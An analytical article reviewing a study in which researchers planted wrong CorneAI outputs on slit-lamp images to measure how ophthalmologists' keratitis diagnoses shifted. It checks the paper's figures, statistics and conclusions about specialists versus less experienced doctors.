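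Three corneal specialists who did not take part as readers reviewed 680 cases. The researchers randomly selected ten cases of each of the six diseases from those on which all three specialists agreed. The AI system, CorneAI, sorts slit-lamp photographs into nine categories and shows a likelihood for each. It classified all 60 images correctly, so there were no natural errors to study. The specialists therefore picked three images of each disease that they thought were hard to classify as infection or immune reaction, and edited CorneAI's output to favour the wrong answer.

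The researchers made 30% of the AI's outputs wrong. They had considered making half of them wrong, but two of the researchers tried that version, saw many obvious errors and stopped trusting the system altogether. Both already knew the correct diagnoses, so ordinary readers might have tolerated more errors.

### A gain and a loss that cancel out

| | AI-right images (42) | AI-wrong images (18) | All images (60) |
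|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 83.3% | 56.3% | 75.2% |
| Assisted | 92.1% | 38.2% | 75.9% |
| Change | +8.8 points | −18.1 points | +0.7 points |

The change over all images was not significant (*P* = 0.59), but both of the changes behind it were (*P* < 0.001). The parts add up to the whole:

0.7 × 83.3 + 0.3 × 56.3 = 75.2

0.7 × 92.1 + 0.3 × 38.2 = 75.9

With AI assistance, the doctors' accuracy was 54 points higher on images the AI got right than on images it got wrong. The gap was already 27 points when they worked unaided. Assistance widened it by raising their accuracy 8.8 points when the AI was right and lowering it 18.1 points when the AI was wrong.

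With that gain and loss, the break-even share of AI-right images, *l* / (*g* + *l*), is

18.1 / (8.8 + 18.1) = 0.67

The researchers had set the share of correct outputs at 70%, just above this point, so overall accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that an AI with an accuracy of about 70% doesn't significantly change ophthalmologists' performance. But if doctors had responded to correct and wrong outputs as they did in the study, overall accuracy would have risen by 3.4 points with a fifth of the outputs wrong and fallen by 4.7 points with half wrong.

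The 67% figure does not apply to other settings, because it depends on how good the doctors were without assistance. On the images the AI read correctly, the 23 doctors gave 161 wrong answers unaided, and assistance reduced that number by 85, or 53%. On the images it misread, they gave 233 right answers unaided, and assistance reduced that number by 75, or 32%. Correct output was therefore more persuasive than false output. The loss was larger in percentage points only because right answers made up a larger share of unaided answers on the misread images than wrong answers did on the others.

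Suppose less skilled doctors, working unaided, were right on 60% of the images the AI got right and 40% of those it got wrong, and changed their answers at the same rates. With the AI's help, they would gain 21 percentage points on the first group and lose 13 on the second, so the break-even share would be only 38%. The break-even share also doesn't account for the harm of treating a fungal infection with steroids.

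### Missed infections and false alarms

For each disease, the table shows how many of 69 answers were correct on images the AI got wrong (23 doctors each read three such images). The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| True disease | False AI output | Right, unaided | Right, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial keratitis | Immunological | 19 | 11 |
| Fungal keratitis | Immunological | 56 | 41 |
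| *Acanthamoeba* keratitis | Immunological | 54 | 46 |
| Peripheral ulcerative keratitis | Infectious | 51 | 33 |
| Marginal keratitis | Infectious | 31 | 13 |
| Phlyctenular keratitis | Infectious | 22 | 14 |

The assisted figure for fungal keratitis is corrected here to 59.4%, or 41 answers, which also produces the overall 38.2%. The paper's table gives 15.9% for all doctors, which can't be an average of its figures for the three groups: 57.1% for corneal specialists, 52.4% for the other board-certified doctors and 66.7% for residents. The table gives the same 15.9% for bacterial keratitis on the line above, so someone probably copied it by mistake. Using it would make the loss on fungal keratitis 65 points instead of 22.

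If infection counts as the positive finding, the two halves of the table show the effects of the AI's misses and false positives separately. On infected eyes, doctors missed the infection in 78 of 207 answers unaided and in 109 when the AI also missed it, a 15-point drop in accuracy. On the other eyes, they wrongly reported an infection in 103 of 207 answers unaided and in 147 when the AI did too, a 21-point drop.

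Of the 31 additional misses, 23 were fungal or *Acanthamoeba* infections, for which Hoffman and colleagues rule out steroids. In a clinic, a laboratory test could still catch the mistake. The review *Peripheral Ulcerative Keratitis* recommends an immediate smear and culture whenever a doctor suspects bacteria, but a doctor who has accepted an immunological diagnosis may no longer suspect them.

### Were the specialists misled?

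| AI-wrong images | Corneal specialists | Other board-certified | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unaided | 76 of 126 (60.3%) | 71 of 126 (56.3%) | 86 of 162 (53.1%) |
| Right, assisted | 67 of 126 (53.2%) | 38 of 126 (30.2%) | 53 of 162 (32.7%) |
| Loss | 7 points | 26 points | 20 points |

The paper's text puts the other board-certified doctors' unaided accuracy at 58.7%, which would mean they lost 28.5 points. But the disease-by-disease results give 56.3%, and only that figure fits both the average for all 23 doctors and the 54.5% that the abstract reports for non-specialists.

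The abstract states that less experienced ophthalmologists were misled by incorrect guidance "but corneal specialists were not". The specialists' fall was not significant (*P* = 0.11), but that doesn't show that the guidance had no effect on them. A *P* value of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, so the standard error was roughly 4.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2. If the true loss is 7 points, a study with this standard error would find a significant result only about one time in three. The researchers also name a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although both sets of results came from the same doctors. A paired test might have detected a smaller change.

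The specialists fell from 17 to 12 correct answers out of 21 on fungal keratitis and from 19 to 15 on peripheral ulcerative keratitis. Their two phlyctenular scores seem to be swapped in the paper's table, because the totals agree only when they are switched back. With that correction, the specialists had a net loss of nine correct answers, seven of them on infected eyes.

A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not establish that the falls differ. The researchers found that specialists were more accurate than the others when shown false output (*P* = 0.039), but they do not report a test of whether the specialists' accuracy fell less. Accuracy among the 16 non-specialists together fell by 23 points, 16 points more than among the specialists. If every answer were independent, that difference would be just over two standard errors. The difference is probably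 real, but with only seven specialists its size is very uncertain.

### Knowledge of the cornea or years of practice

General experience did not protect board-certified ophthalmologists who specialised outside the cornea from being misled, although the paper's title credits "clinical experience". They had more than twice as many years in ophthalmology as the residents and lost at least as much accuracy. Unaided, they were only 3 points more accurate than the residents on the 18 images, which may be because someone who mostly treats glaucoma or cataract sees too little keratitis to become much better at telling its causes apart.

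Specialist knowledge is the obvious alternative explanation, but the comparison does not separate it from experience, because the corneal specialists had also practised about twice as long as the other board-certified doctors. That difference was not significant (*P* = 0.068), but with seven people in each group, this is weak evidence that the groups had similar experience. Years of experience varied widely among the specialists, so their individual scores might show whether the less experienced ones resisted the false output as well as the more experienced ones, but the paper gives only averages.

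Unaided, the specialists were only 4 points more accurate than the other board-certified doctors on the 18 images, but with the false output on screen, they were 23 points more accurate. So if the specialists' knowledge did protect them, it did more than simply give them the right answer.

The corneal specialists seem to have been better than the other groups at judging when to follow the AI. On images the AI read correctly, they made 27 errors unaided and 12 with assistance, so they corrected about half, much like the other groups. This suggests they did not just ignore the AI, though practice may explain some of the corrections. On images the AI misread, they lost a net 12% of their right answers, compared with 46% for the other board-certified doctors and 38% for residents.

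Research in other specialties has found similar results but rarely separates knowledge from seniority. In the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists were right on 24.8% of cases with a wrong suggestion, much closer to the inexperienced readers than to the very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

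Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Most of the studies in their review defined experts by years of practice or level of training. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, because results from so few people are unlikely to generalise to other clinicians. The keratitis experiment had 23 participants, so it would not have qualified.

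### Choosing hard images to falsify

The researchers falsified the AI output only on images they considered hard, and the doctors did find those images harder. Before seeing any AI output, the doctors recognised bacterial keratitis 79.5% of the time on the seven images where the AI would be right and 27.5% of the time on the three where it would be wrong, a difference of 52 points.

The choice of images could have made the loss larger or smaller. Doctors have fewer right answers to lose on a hard image, but they may abandon them more easily. They gave up a net 15% to 35% of their right answers on the three diseases where most unaided answers were right, and 36% to 58% on the three where fewer than half were right. With three images per disease, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people defer to the AI when they are unsure.

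The researchers argue that hard cases are common in practice, so falsifying CorneAI's answers on them is realistic. But CorneAI had classified all 18 images correctly, and its real errors may look different. Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), from the same group, studied some of those errors in *Artificial intelligence support improves diagnosis accuracy in anterior segment eye diseases*. They asked 40 ophthalmologists to sort 100 images into CorneAI's nine categories. CorneAI classified 86 correctly, and the doctors' accuracy rose from 79.2% to 88.8% with its help.

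Maehara and colleagues give separate scores for four images on which CorneAI's first suggestion was wrong but it showed other possibilities too.

| Correct diagnosis in CorneAI's list | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 14.3% | 29.3% |
| Third | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Second | 88.1% | 82% |
| Absent | 21.4% | 9.8% |

Average accuracy on these four images barely changed. The largest proportional fall was on the image for which CorneAI did not list the correct diagnosis. Four images are far too few to show that natural errors do less harm than planted ones, but doctors may find it easier to avoid a mistake when the AI shows a second or third possibility than when it gives one confident false answer.

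### The order of the tests and the choice of two answers

Every doctor took the unaided test first, and the paper does not state how long they waited before the second test. Doctors who remembered their first answers may have stuck to them, which would make the false output look less harmful. In their study of natural errors, Maehara and colleagues left two to four weeks between tests and shuffled the images.

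Practice could also hide part of the loss, as in the glaucoma study. If a second look alone would have raised accuracy by 3 points on both sets of images, the true gain would be 5.8 points and the true loss 21.1. The break-even share would rise from 67% to 78%, and at the study's 70%, doctors would have done slightly worse than with a second unaided reading.

The two-way choice makes the results easy to interpret, because when the AI is wrong, every wrong answer is also the AI's answer. Doctors gave that answer 61.8% of the time with the false output on screen and 43.7% of the time without it. But having only two options also makes the AI easier to resist than it would be in a clinic, because a doctor who merely doubted the output could choose the other option and be right. Among the optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' study, who had three options, most of those who rejected wrong advice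 still seem to have chosen another wrong answer. A doctor with a real patient has many more possible diagnoses to consider, but can also ask about contact lenses, earlier eye drops or joint disease, which the readers of these photographs could not do.
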